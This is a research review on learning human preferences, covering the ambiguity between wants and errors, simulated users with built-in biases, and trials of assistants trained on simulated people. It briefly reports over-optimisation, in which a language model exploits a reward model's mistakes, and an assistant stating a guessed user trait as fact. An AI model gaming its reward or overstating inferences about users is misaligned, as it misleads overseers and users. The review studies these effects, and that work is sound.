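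Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events with laws and starting conditions, and they too could choose a strange division, such as a law that lists everything that happens. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers a similar comparison. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for practical purposes, but two accounts of a person's preferences that predict the same behaviour may lead an assistant to do opposite things. Observing that behaviour cannot change the accounts' relative probability.

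A second referee made the more practical point that existing methods perform well enough despite the well-known ambiguity. This is a fair defence of using them to train a robot to copy an expert's driving, since all the explanations of the expert's choices lead to the same driving. It doesn't apply to an assistant that has to decide when to correct a user's mistake, because the explanations differ on which choices are mistakes.

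A learner can treat what people say they want as evidence of what they want only if it assumes that their statements are sincere and well informed. For example, someone may say that they meant to exercise but watched television instead. That statement is another piece of behaviour, and the learner can't derive the assumption from behaviour alone. The assumption is often sensible, and it is much weaker than assuming that people never err. But the anchoring experiments show that people's stated values can depend on an arbitrary number.

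Looking at how a person reaches a decision, as well as what they choose, could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money and be judging her opponent's cards by probability, or she may want him to win and be judging them by his confident manner. She acts the same way in both cases, but the internal process differs. A learner that could observe this process would still need to know which parts of it represent her goals and which represent her beliefs about the cards, and the brain doesn't label them.

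### Experiments that change the situation

Experiments can distinguish some explanations of a person's choices that observation can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain results. For example, a diner might choose between two restaurants that serve good meals 20% and 60% of the time. If the diner recognises every good meal but remembers half of the bad ones as good, the restaurants seem to serve good meals 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased diner with the same starting beliefs and way of deciding, whose restaurants actually served good meals at those rates, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. From the choices alone, an observer can only guess which diner is biased.

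Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make a favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against a confident belief, keeps choosing it. They prove that a long enough run of failures can separate these two users with any desired reliability, if the biased user was already confident enough. The test can fail for a fixed bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. They leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

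Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to such an experiment, because the observer has to know the two candidate ways of thinking in advance. But the experiment shows that an assumption about planning can have consequences that a developer can test. Outside a study, it would be strange for an assistant to deliberately make a user's favourite option fail.

### The assumption that simulated people supply

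Shah and colleagues describe two assumptions that might let a learner infer both what people want and what errors they make. The first is that people are close to optimal, which rules out explanations in which they always choose wrongly. The second is that what people want is already known for some tasks, so the learner can use those tasks to learn how people plan and apply that to other tasks. Both approaches also assume that people plan in much the same way across similar tasks.

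Simulated people seem to provide what the second method needs, because their designer writes both the reward and the planner. After enough examples, a learner can infer the reward from behaviour very accurately. But it does this by learning to reverse the designer's planner, so its success is not evidence that real people plan that way.

Suppose three designers build simulated people for the disease problem. The first gives everyone a true preference and has the wording about deaths mislead them. The second has the wording about lives saved mislead them instead. The third adds random errors unrelated to the wording. Each designer trains a learner and tests it on new simulated people of the same design. With enough answers, all three learners do well.

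Now a real person answers six questions, choosing the certain option in the three about lives saved and the gamble in the three about deaths. The first learner infers that this person wants the certain option, the second that they want the gamble, and the third that they are indifferent. If five of the six questions had been about lives saved, the third learner would have inferred a strong preference for the certain option, with log-odds of 1.6.

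The actual answers are evidence against the third design. If the person were indifferent and chose at random, this exact pattern would have a 1 in 64 chance of occurring. A developer who recorded the wording could notice that and reject the assumption of random slips. But no number of such answers could distinguish between the first two designs, which predict the same choices but attribute different preferences to the person. Both also assume that the person has one true preference and that the wording only distorts it, and the choices can't test this assumption.

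Every value learner needs some assumption of this kind, and the designer's may be right. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour they observe. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI system might acquire these assumptions by treating psychology research as roughly true. A simulated person built from a language model might absorb some of them from human writing, but the designer would then find them harder to identify and defend.

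A developer can also try to make the assumption true. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in ways that fit the learner's model more closely. Such answers would be easier to learn from but, as with the market experiments that punished inconsistency, people might become more consistent without having discovered what they wanted.

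## Simulations with artificial people whose errors are known

The designer of a simulated person chooses what the person wants and what errors they make, and can therefore measure how much a particular kind of error misleads a value learner. The classic experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used small grids, simple robots and early language models. Learners generally handled errors when their assumptions about the kind of error were roughly right, but could go badly wrong otherwise.

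### Random errors and unhelpful answers

*B-Pref* compares six simulated teachers, who watch pairs of clips of a simulated robot and say which is better. All six work out their answers from the same built-in reward, and five of them have one flaw each:

| Teacher | How it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Random | Picks with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
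| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step of a clip 10% less weight than the step after it |
| Skipping | Declines to compare two clips if neither is good enough |
| Indifferent | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |

The short-sighted teacher is extreme, giving the first step of a 50-step clip less than 1% as much weight as the last.

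Two learning algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. *B-Pref*'s discussion of the results doesn't place the short-sighted teacher in either group. On a hard task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the perfect one. This may be because a perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips barely differ, and the learner can't tell that answer from a choice of a clip that was much better.

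The random teacher makes the kind of errors the learner assumes, so more answers should eventually make up for them, but the walking tasks allowed at most 2,000 questions. The mistaken teacher's errors don't fit the learner's assumption, because it reverses obvious comparisons as often as close ones. If one clip scores 5 points more than another, a wrong answer has a 0.7% chance under the Bradley-Terry model, but this teacher gives one 10% of the time. Training the learner to treat every answer as 95% certain helped slightly.

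Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated a team of 100 raters for each task, with random amounts of noise, short-sightedness, indifference and mistakes. Their method kept the predicted rewards within a narrow range so that contradictory answers couldn't shift them much. It outperformed existing methods and aimed for the result that a perfect rater would produce. That was the right target because every contradiction was a departure from one built-in reward. With real people, such a method could also smooth over contradictions that are part of their preferences.

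Random errors can also make a test more realistic. When developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, people at first like its answers more. Further training eventually leads to over-optimisation, where the scores keep rising but people like the answers less because the language model is exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for this effect with three sources of comparisons. The first was paid human raters. The second was GPT-4 with a single prompt, which agreed with the human majority about as often as an individual human did (65% against 66%). The third was a pool of 13 simulated raters built from different models and prompts, with 25% of their answers reversed at random.

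Over-optimisation appeared with the human raters and the noisy pool, but not with the single GPT-4 rater. A developer who relied on that rater would have concluded that training could safely run much longer than it could with people, and that generating 1,024 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one worked much better than reinforcement learning. The human data contradicted this second conclusion.

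Dubois and colleagues measured how often a new answer from each source differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. These rates are direct evidence that simulated raters can be too consistent for testing a training method, even when they agree with people as often as people agree with one another.

For training a model that people would use, however, the consistent rater was better. Human raters compared each trained model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

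| Source of the training comparisons | How often people preferred the trained model |
| --- | --- |
| Human raters | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| Noisy pool | 43% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |

The reversed answers made the simulation more realistic but gave the learner no information about what people want. Random reversals seemed to produce some over-optimisation even without the 13 different raters, so they didn't need to resemble human inconsistency in any detail to have this effect. The human figure of 35% includes both disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person, so it doesn't show how much noise a simulation of a single user should have.

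### Systematic errors, known and unknown

Systematic errors can help a learner that understands them to infer preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever preferences they had. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

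The short-sighted drivers therefore revealed more about what they wanted. For drivers known to plan three steps ahead, the learner gave their true preferences an average probability of about 50% (geometric mean). This fell to 44% for five steps and 25% for seven, which is no better than a blind guess among four possibilities.

Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who always picks the better option shows which one they prefer but not how strongly. Someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model makes fewer errors when the two options differ more in value, so their error rate reveals the size of the difference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a noisy person's behaviour fully reveals their reward function, while a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about it.

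They also tested eight kinds of error in small random environments. At its most favourable degree, each of seven errors let the learner infer more than it could from a rational person. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Extreme versions of an error often made inference worse.

All of this requires the learner to know how the person errs. When it wrongly assumed ordinary random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person has considered both will infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the large one.

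The learner's model of the errors doesn't have to be exact, though. In many cases, assuming the right kind of error to the wrong degree still gave much better results than assuming random error, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another.

A learner might instead work out the errors for itself. Shah and colleagues tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people looking for rewards on a grid. One kind planned perfectly, and five had systematic flaws such as overconfidence or giving in to nearby temptations. The other six were the same people with random errors added. After inferring the rewards, the learner planned its own route, and its score was the share of the maximum reward that this route earned:

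| How the learner treated errors | Average over all 12 | Person with no errors | Person with only random errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed there were none | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumed random errors | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned them from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned them without known rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but they relied on a neural network that could only approximate planning. With an exact planner, the score for the person with no errors rose to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the accuracy lost through approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the errors.

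The full results are more mixed. An exact planner that assumed people were nearly perfect scored between 87% and 99% for the five people with only systematic flaws, and beat the method that learned from known rewards in each case. For the person with only random errors, the planner scored 8.7% and the learning method scored 91.4%. So the more flexible learning method was worth using when the fixed assumption was badly wrong, but a slightly wrong assumption did little harm.

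Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how small a learner's mistake about human behaviour has to be for it to infer a person's reward accurately. Their first theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as steering. For any record of such behaviour, they can construct a person who acts almost exactly as the learner predicts, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

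Within narrow bands, the construction makes the recorded actions far more likely under a very different reward. The bands are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but they contain all of the learner's evidence. A real person's quirks are very unlikely to match the data a learner happens to collect in this way, so the construction is a weak reason to expect disaster in practice.

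Their second theorem rules out such people with a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a person already prefers tea to coffee, making tea more rewarding can't make them switch to coffee. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

Here c is a positive number that measures how sharply the probability of an action peaks as the assumed reward varies. The average error in the model measures how far the learner's predicted action probabilities are from the person's real ones. Halving this error halves the limit on the right, but the limit can still be large if c is small.

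Hong and colleagues also tested this with data from ten people who steered a spacecraft to a landing pad in a game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location from this behaviour. The researchers first gave it a model of a near-perfect pilot, then gradually blended in a model that imitated the human players. The error in the inferred location fell as the blended model became more like the human players.

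That is encouraging, but the theorem assumes that the data identify a single reward, which sets aside the ambiguity between wants and errors that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The model's error is also about how someone acts given what they want. The researchers could measure it in the game because they knew where the pad was.

In the disease problem, a developer can't tell which designer's model has the smaller error, because designers who disagree about which wording misleads people predict the same choices, even though they expect different behaviour from someone who wants the certain option.

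### Answers that only look like errors

A designer may also misunderstand what a person is judging. *B-Pref*'s teachers judge a clip by adding up its rewards, except for the short-sighted teacher, which weights them. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The second clip has the lower total because the scrape carries a penalty, so by this measure someone who prefers it seems to have made a mistake.

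Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions in a clip. Their measure is regret, the amount of reward lost by not acting perfectly. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

The value of a situation is the most reward anyone could still get from it. Say the speeding car starts in a situation worth 10, receives no reward or penalty during the clip, and ends in one worth −50, so its regret is 60. The other car starts in a situation worth 9, loses 1 point for the scrape, and ends in one worth 10, so its regret is 0. The person who prefers the second clip is therefore consistent.

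A teacher who judges by total reward can also leave out information that the learner needs. Suppose a robot can do nothing, or take a gamble with equal chances of gaining 11 points and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average, but with a prize of 9 points it would lose half a point. An error-free teacher who compares the outcomes gives the same answers in both cases, ranking a win above doing nothing and doing nothing above a loss. The learner could not work out whether to take the gamble from any number of these answers.

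A teacher who judges by regret would favour the gamble in the first case and doing nothing in the second. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind are always enough to identify a reward function with the same best courses of action as the true one.

They then tested both measures on simulated answers and on answers from people recruited online. The task was a delivery game with fixed points, such as 50 for reaching the destination. Regret predicted the human answers better, and agents trained with it tended to perform better by the game's rules. So at least some of what a learner would have treated as human error in this game was the designer's error. People might judge clips differently in other tasks, and regret assumes that they can recognise good decisions.

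### Imperfect simulated people as a starting point

Coherent simulated people can be useful even when real people are inconsistent. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the learner that was not told any rewards first practised on simulated people who planned perfectly, then adjusted to flawed ones. Without that practice, its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%.

Skipping the practice improved the learner's predictions. On new grids, the learner without practice predicted 72% of the actions of the person with no errors, compared with 64% for the learner that had practised. But the learner without practice had learned almost nothing about what people wanted, so a developer who tested only predictions would have chosen the wrong version.

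Simulated people can also start with human-like flaws. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) uses a psychological model of gambling choices called BEAST. It combines each gamble's average payoff with four tendencies: expecting the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, focusing on whether outcomes are gains or losses, and avoiding the option more likely to cause regret. The last tendency resembles the fund manager's rule of picking the option more likely to win, so BEAST's choices may not always fit a single ranking.

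Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to predict human choices in about 100,000 gambling problems of one type and 85,000 of another. They trained neural networks on these predictions and then, in much smaller steps, on human choices from two prediction contests. The contests had only 90 and 210 problems, including those reserved for testing. The networks predicted the choices in both contests more accurately than any previous model. The researchers also collected more than 240,000 human judgments on over 13,000 problems, and found that training on BEAST's predictions first still reduced errors and made training more efficient.

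The benefit is probably largest when human data are scarce. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews comparisons of psychological models with machine learning. Psychological models tended to do better with 90 problems, but with about 10,000, a neural network without any built-in psychology outperformed every existing theory. An assistant has very little data about a new user, so a rough psychological model could be a good place to start.

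In this approach, human choices correct the model's mistakes, a safeguard that training only on simulated people lacks. Its goal is also easier, because the networks could predict what proportion of people would choose each gamble without deciding whether any of those choices were errors.

### People with no built-in ranking

Most of the simulated people in these experiments have a ground-truth reward, no matter how many flaws the designer adds. The same is true of the 2026 simulations by Asghari and colleagues and by Hyk and Saisubramanian, whose contradictory user still had a fixed profile for the assistant to recover.

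Simulations therefore almost never include people with no settled preference, and this affects which learners score well. Suppose one learner always produces a ranking, while another sometimes reports that a person doesn't have one. If every simulated person has a ranking, that report is always wrong. A developer who picks the higher-scoring learner will favour the first, even if the simulated people make more errors.

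A designer could simulate someone whose preferences form during questioning. For example, a person based on Ariely and colleagues' account of anchoring might accept any price from $10 to $30 for a bottle of wine until the first number mentioned settled their answer. The right answer, which the designer would still know, would be the range and the effect of the first number. A learner that confidently reported a value of $28 would fail the test, even if it predicted every later answer in the conversation.

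## Trials with real users of systems trained on simulated ones

Most of the simulations above used simulated people for both training and testing. A more direct test is to train a system on simulated people and then have real people use it. Only a few research groups have done this, and none varied the coherence of the simulated people's preferences while keeping everything else the same.

### A personalised assistant and fifty people

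In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to adapt its answers to a user based on a few of that user's choices. During training, the model receives up to eight pairs of answers marked with one user's choices, and learns to favour the answer that the same user chose on a new question. Eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most 256 (2⁸) kinds of user, so the model has to infer the user's other preferences from patterns among the users in its training data.

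This method needs many choices from each of many users. Singh and colleagues knew of no suitable public dataset from real people, so they generated more than a million choices with language models. The part they later tested on people covers everyday questions, such as what to do at the weekend. It has 1,500 personas, short descriptions of imaginary users of different ages, genders and places. The researchers gave a language model a persona and had it pick the answer that this user would prefer.

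The first personas were too short to settle many of the choices. If a description didn't mention food, the labelling model might pick vegan cake recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in another. Singh and colleagues therefore had a model such as GPT-4o expand each persona while labelling a set of pairs. When the description didn't settle a choice, the model picked an answer at random and added a line to the persona so that a future labeller would decide the same way. The researchers then relabelled the pairs using the finished persona. They also showed the labelling model each pair in both orders and discarded any pair whose label changed with the order.

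To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o label the same pairs ten times each and calculated the entropy of the labels. If GPT-4o picks the first answer with probability p, then

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 if the label never changes and 0.69 if it is a coin toss. Rewriting the personas lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.13, roughly the difference between a 66:34 split and a 97:3 split. The original labels may have been even less informative than 66:34 suggests, because ten tosses of a fair coin usually come out slightly uneven, and their entropy also averages 0.64.

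A random first choice that constrains all later ones is much like the arbitrary prices in the anchoring experiments of Ariely and colleagues. But a real person might make a different first choice next week, while a persona permanently keeps the lines added to it. The training data therefore contain hardly any users who haven't yet formed a preference.

For the trial, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person first chose between two answers to each of nine questions. They then chose, for 11 more questions, between an answer from the personalised model and one from a comparison model. They preferred the personalised answer about 68% of the time against the original model, and 72% against a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the synthetic data. The researchers kept the answers similar in length, formatting and number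 of viewpoints so that these features wouldn't decide the result.

That is a good result for a three-billion-parameter model whose personalisation training used no real people's choices. With simulated users, the same method won 83% of the time against the original model. Real people are inconsistent, which may explain part of the drop, but they also differ from personas in many other ways.

Neither comparison model adapted to the user, which makes the 68% harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on the synthetic choices without information about who had made them, and it beat the original model 72% of the time with simulated users. Some of the personalised model's success with real people could therefore come from better answers in general. Showing people answers personalised to somebody else would have separated this general improvement from the effect of personalisation.

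### Why consistent labels might help

Singh and colleagues argue that a model can learn to adapt to new users only if the simulated users share some structure. Otherwise it may learn shortcuts that fail on anyone new. They compare their approach to robotics, where developers vary the simulated world widely in the hope that the real one will fall within the range. They say that diversity among simulated users provides this range, and that consistency makes it possible to learn each user's preferences. They add that the random picks make personas less stereotyped, because they can give a persona tastes that a language model wouldn't have predicted.

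Consistency can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to tell what kind of user is answering. Suppose there are two kinds of user, who lean opposite ways on every question. If users choose the answer they lean towards 97% of the time, a single answer identifies the kind of user with 97% confidence. If they choose it 66% of the time, it takes about 15 answers on average to provide as much evidence.

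By the same arithmetic, a learner that expects users to be more consistent than they are will be overconfident. Suppose a real user's choices split 66:34, and the user gives five answers that suggest one kind and three that suggest the other. The right level of confidence in the first kind is 79%. A learner that assumes a 97:3 split will be 99.9% confident, because a lead of two answers would be almost conclusive if users were that consistent.

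One of the paper's examples suggests how a model can come to treat a guess about a user as fact. In a variant of the system, the model writes a description of the user before answering. The persona was a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures and values long-term financial security. From the blogger's choices, the model inferred that the user "may" value environmental sustainability, which isn't in the persona. Its final answer, about volunteering, dropped the "may" and began "Based on your affinity for human connections, personal growth, and environmental sustainability".

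The paper does not isolate the effect of consistency. Singh and colleagues report no version trained on the original personas, and their appendices vary only the amount of data and the number of example choices. With simulated users, the win rate rose from 70% with a tenth of the data to 83% with all of it, and from 66% with one example choice to 83% with eight. Rewriting the personas made the labels more consistent, as measured by entropy, but the paper does not test whether this helped real users.

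In another appendix, they suggest developers could use the same entropy measure to filter out real users whose choices are too noisy. This would probably make training easier, but it would also remove the people a learner is most likely to misread.

The trial left out questions about values, partly because personalised answers to them could reinforce a user's biases. Singh and colleagues also applied their method to PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices that includes political and moral questions. The method predicted 83% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 62% for a method that ignores who is choosing. They appear to have trained it on PRISM too, so this is evidence that the method can learn from real choices, but it doesn't show that training on simulated people prepares a system for questions about values.

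### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, each in conversation with a different simulated user. They used the same training algorithm for every copy, and the same AI judges scored all the conversations with the same rubric.

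Suh and colleagues compared two user simulators built from the same language model. For one, they used the usual method of prompting the model to role-play a user with a goal, such as rewriting a text concisely. They fine-tuned the other on users' messages from about 270,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models.

They then recruited 283 people to try the assistants. Each participant chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and held a conversation of at least five turns. At every turn, the participant saw answers from two assistants side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from that answer.

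| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with role-play brought no detectable benefit to people, although it had looked very successful in simulation. In conversations with the same role-playing user, the judges' average score had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 88.7 with that user, despite never having encountered that user before. When both assistants talked to the fitted simulator, the one trained with role-play scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the other.

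Suh and colleagues attribute this to the predictability of role-playing models, which tend to be cooperative and well organised, as Zhou and colleagues also found. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

More elaborate role-play helped somewhat on WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations and scored here by AI judges. The assistant trained with basic role-play beat the untrained one 55% of the time. This rose to 61% when the role-playing user started from a real person's first message and had a personality trait such as impatience. Training with the fitted simulator raised it to 68%. Using larger models for role-play didn't help significantly, but using a larger fitted simulator raised the figure to 75%. Real people didn't try the assistants from these extra experiments.

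An assistant trained on single turns from real conversations, with no simulated user, did about as well on WildBench as the one trained with the fitted simulator. The benchmark's format favours single-turn training, but the result suggests that much of the benefit came from training on real messages.

The experiment varied how realistic the conversation was, but not how coherent the user's wishes were. Every simulated user had one goal throughout, including those played by the fitted simulator. A language model had written these goals by summarising complete conversations. If a real user had asked for a formal letter and decided halfway through to make it funny, the summary might describe a funny letter as the goal all along. The judges saw the same summary when they scored the assistant.

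The real participants also had help deciding what they wanted. Before the conversation, they picked a goal from a list and answered questions about it, such as who the audience was. Some may have changed their minds anyway, but the researchers didn't measure this.

The fitted simulator may reproduce some of the wavering in real users' messages. If so, the experiment can't separate the effect of that wavering from the effects of the simulator's other realistic features, such as typing errors, message length and when it ends a conversation.

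### Partners who play too well

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested training with simulated partners who pursue a goal almost perfectly. They used Overcooked, a game in which players coordinate in a kitchen. As Suh and colleagues describe this work, AI players that trained with one another could settle on conventions that failed with human partners. A player trained with a model of real human play coordinated with people successfully. Everyone in the game wants the same dishes served, so the problem is training for a partner who always makes the best move, not misreading preferences.

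In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem, in which an assistant doesn't know what its partner wants. In their version of the game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant has to infer the design from the person's actions and help build it. The two share a score, which rises with each correct action and falls with each wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, so the assistant can't check them one by one.

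The researchers needed a simulated builder for training and compared eight. Two of them simply tried to maximise the score. Three imitated 18 recorded sessions by five people, and another three combined imitation with planning. These are the two score maximisers and the versions of the others that used all the recordings:

| Builder | Error in predicting real people's actions | House complete after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
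| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score maximiser trained by reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| Score maximiser that also plans ahead | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

The simulated builders that maximised score built far too quickly and predicted people's actions badly. The builder trained by imitation predicted each action well, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real people. Adding planning brought its speed close to theirs, with little loss of accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues used this combination of imitation and planning to train their final assistant.

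They also trained an assistant with each of the eight builders and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two score maximisers did worst, which the researchers take as evidence against modelling people as rational. However, six of the eight builders came from the same human recordings, which favours assistants trained with one of those six. No real person tried the assistants trained with score maximisers.

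Sixteen people took part in the trial. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with the final assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated the final assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the final assistant than alone.

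Participants particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others that were wrong in the same way. This works well when the builder has a blueprint, because a correction is then good evidence about a fixed plan. Someone designing the house as they went might remove one block to see how it looked, and the assistant might then remove the rest of the row.

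### Why the results seem to disagree

Singh and colleagues seem to show that tidy simulated people are useful, Suh and colleagues that they are useless, and the Overcooked experiments that they do harm. But the trials concern different kinds of tidiness, and most of them gave the real participants a goal:

| Trial | What the researchers compared | What real participants wanted | What was realistic about the simulated people |
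| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues | A personalised model and models that don't adapt | Recommendations to suit their own tastes | The variety of users and answers |
| Suh and colleagues | Assistants trained with different simulated users | A piece of writing that they chose from a list | Messages, in the fitted simulator |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Assistants trained by different methods | A house shown on a blueprint | The speed and choice of actions |

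A person can have a stable goal but explain it badly and pursue it clumsily. Singh and colleagues made simulated users' goals more stable, Suh and colleagues made the users' explanations more realistic, and Laidlaw and colleagues made the users' actions more realistic. All the results are compatible with the view that a simulated user should have a stable goal and behave like a human in every other way.

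The trial results are also compatible with the view that giving simulated users stable goals is a mistake, because none of the trials checked whether its participants had stable goals. Singh and colleagues came closest to testing people without them, since some participants may have had no firm taste in podcasts or weekend plans, but the researchers didn't repeat questions to find out.

The inconsistency that Singh and colleagues removed was also not much like human inconsistency. The labelling model could switch between vegan cakes and steakhouses because the persona didn't mention food, whereas a person might switch because the question was worded differently or because another restaurant was on the list. Removing nearly random labels should help almost any learner, but removing a real dependence on wording may not.

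*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers still find consistent labels attractive. It compared human and synthetic preference data as training data at equal cost. A human example cost about $1.30 and a synthetic one between one and two cents. On budgets of up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data for giving helpful answers and writing summaries.

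The main reason may be quantity. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Two of the three models gave more helpful answers when trained on $13,000 worth of human examples than they did at their best with synthetic ones, but none summarised better. An AI judge scored all the results, so the study doesn't show which models people would prefer to use.

The labels were also more consistent than single judgments would have been. Banerjee and colleagues had a model judge each pair 32 times and kept only the majority verdict. A 17–15 split produced the same label as a unanimous vote, so a learner given only these labels can't tell which pairs were close, though human labels have reliability problems too.

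### The missing experiment

The closest precedent for a direct test is AlpacaFarm, in which people preferred the model trained on the consistent AI rater to the one trained on the noisy pool. Dubois and colleagues found the noisy pool useful for comparing training methods, because it ranked them almost exactly as human data did. But the experiment can't establish whether coherence made the difference, because the pool differed from the single rater in several ways and its reversals were purely random.

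A better experiment could start from the system that Singh and colleagues built. Researchers would train four copies on the same questions and answers, with the same number of choices from each simulated user. The copies would differ only in how those users choose when their persona doesn't settle the matter:

| Simulated users | How they choose when the persona is silent |
| --- | --- |
| Settled | Pick at random once and keep to it |
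| Noisy | Pick once, but reverse some later answers at random |
| Dependent on the question | On some topics, make a separate pick for each wording or set of options, and keep to those |
| Dependent on the occasion | On some topics, make a new pick in each session and keep to it until the session ends |

The last three groups should depart from their original picks equally often. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the amount of inconsistency or its kind. They could set this rate by asking real people the same questions twice, both within a session and weeks apart.

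Real participants would then answer a set of questions, some in two wordings, and return a few weeks later to answer more. The questions should include familiar topics such as breakfast, unfamiliar ones such as a new medical treatment, and some of the value questions that Singh and colleagues left out. The researchers should record which copy's answers people prefer and test how well each copy predicts people's choices when a question is reworded. They should also check whether each copy's predictions are right as often as its stated confidence implies.

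If training on settled users causes false coherence, the copy trained on them should do well with participants whose answers stay the same and be overconfident with those whose answers change. The copy trained on users whose preferences depend on the question should do better with the second group, while the copy trained on noisy users might be less confident without predicting any better. If the settled copy did equally well with both groups, false coherence would be a much smaller practical problem for this kind of assistant than the earlier experiments suggest.

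A personalised answer can change the preference it is meant to serve. Someone who is repeatedly and wrongly told that they care about sustainability may start choosing accordingly, and the mistake would then look like a correct prediction. Some participants should therefore return for the second session without having seen any personalised answers.

The trial would have to be larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, researchers need about 800 independent judgments. Detecting a five-point difference between two equal groups of participants takes about 3,100 judgments. Singh and colleagues collected 550 judgments, 11 from each of 50 people, and answers from the same person aren't fully independent.

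Such a trial would still be affordable. Singh and colleagues trained each version of their model in eight hours on eight processors. Suh and colleagues paid participants $10 for about 40 minutes, so paying 400 people for two such sessions would cost $8,000.

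## Studies of the people who rate AI answers

None of the trials with real users tested whether participants would answer the same question the same way twice. Some researchers have tested this for the people who rate AI answers, whose judgments are used to train reward models. Their ratings show inconsistencies like those found in the laboratory, although some of the most striking published figures measure something else.

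### Asking again, or asking differently

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions taken from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times for 68% of those pairs. People would be just as consistent if they chose at random each time, with an 80% chance of picking one answer and a 20% chance of picking the other.

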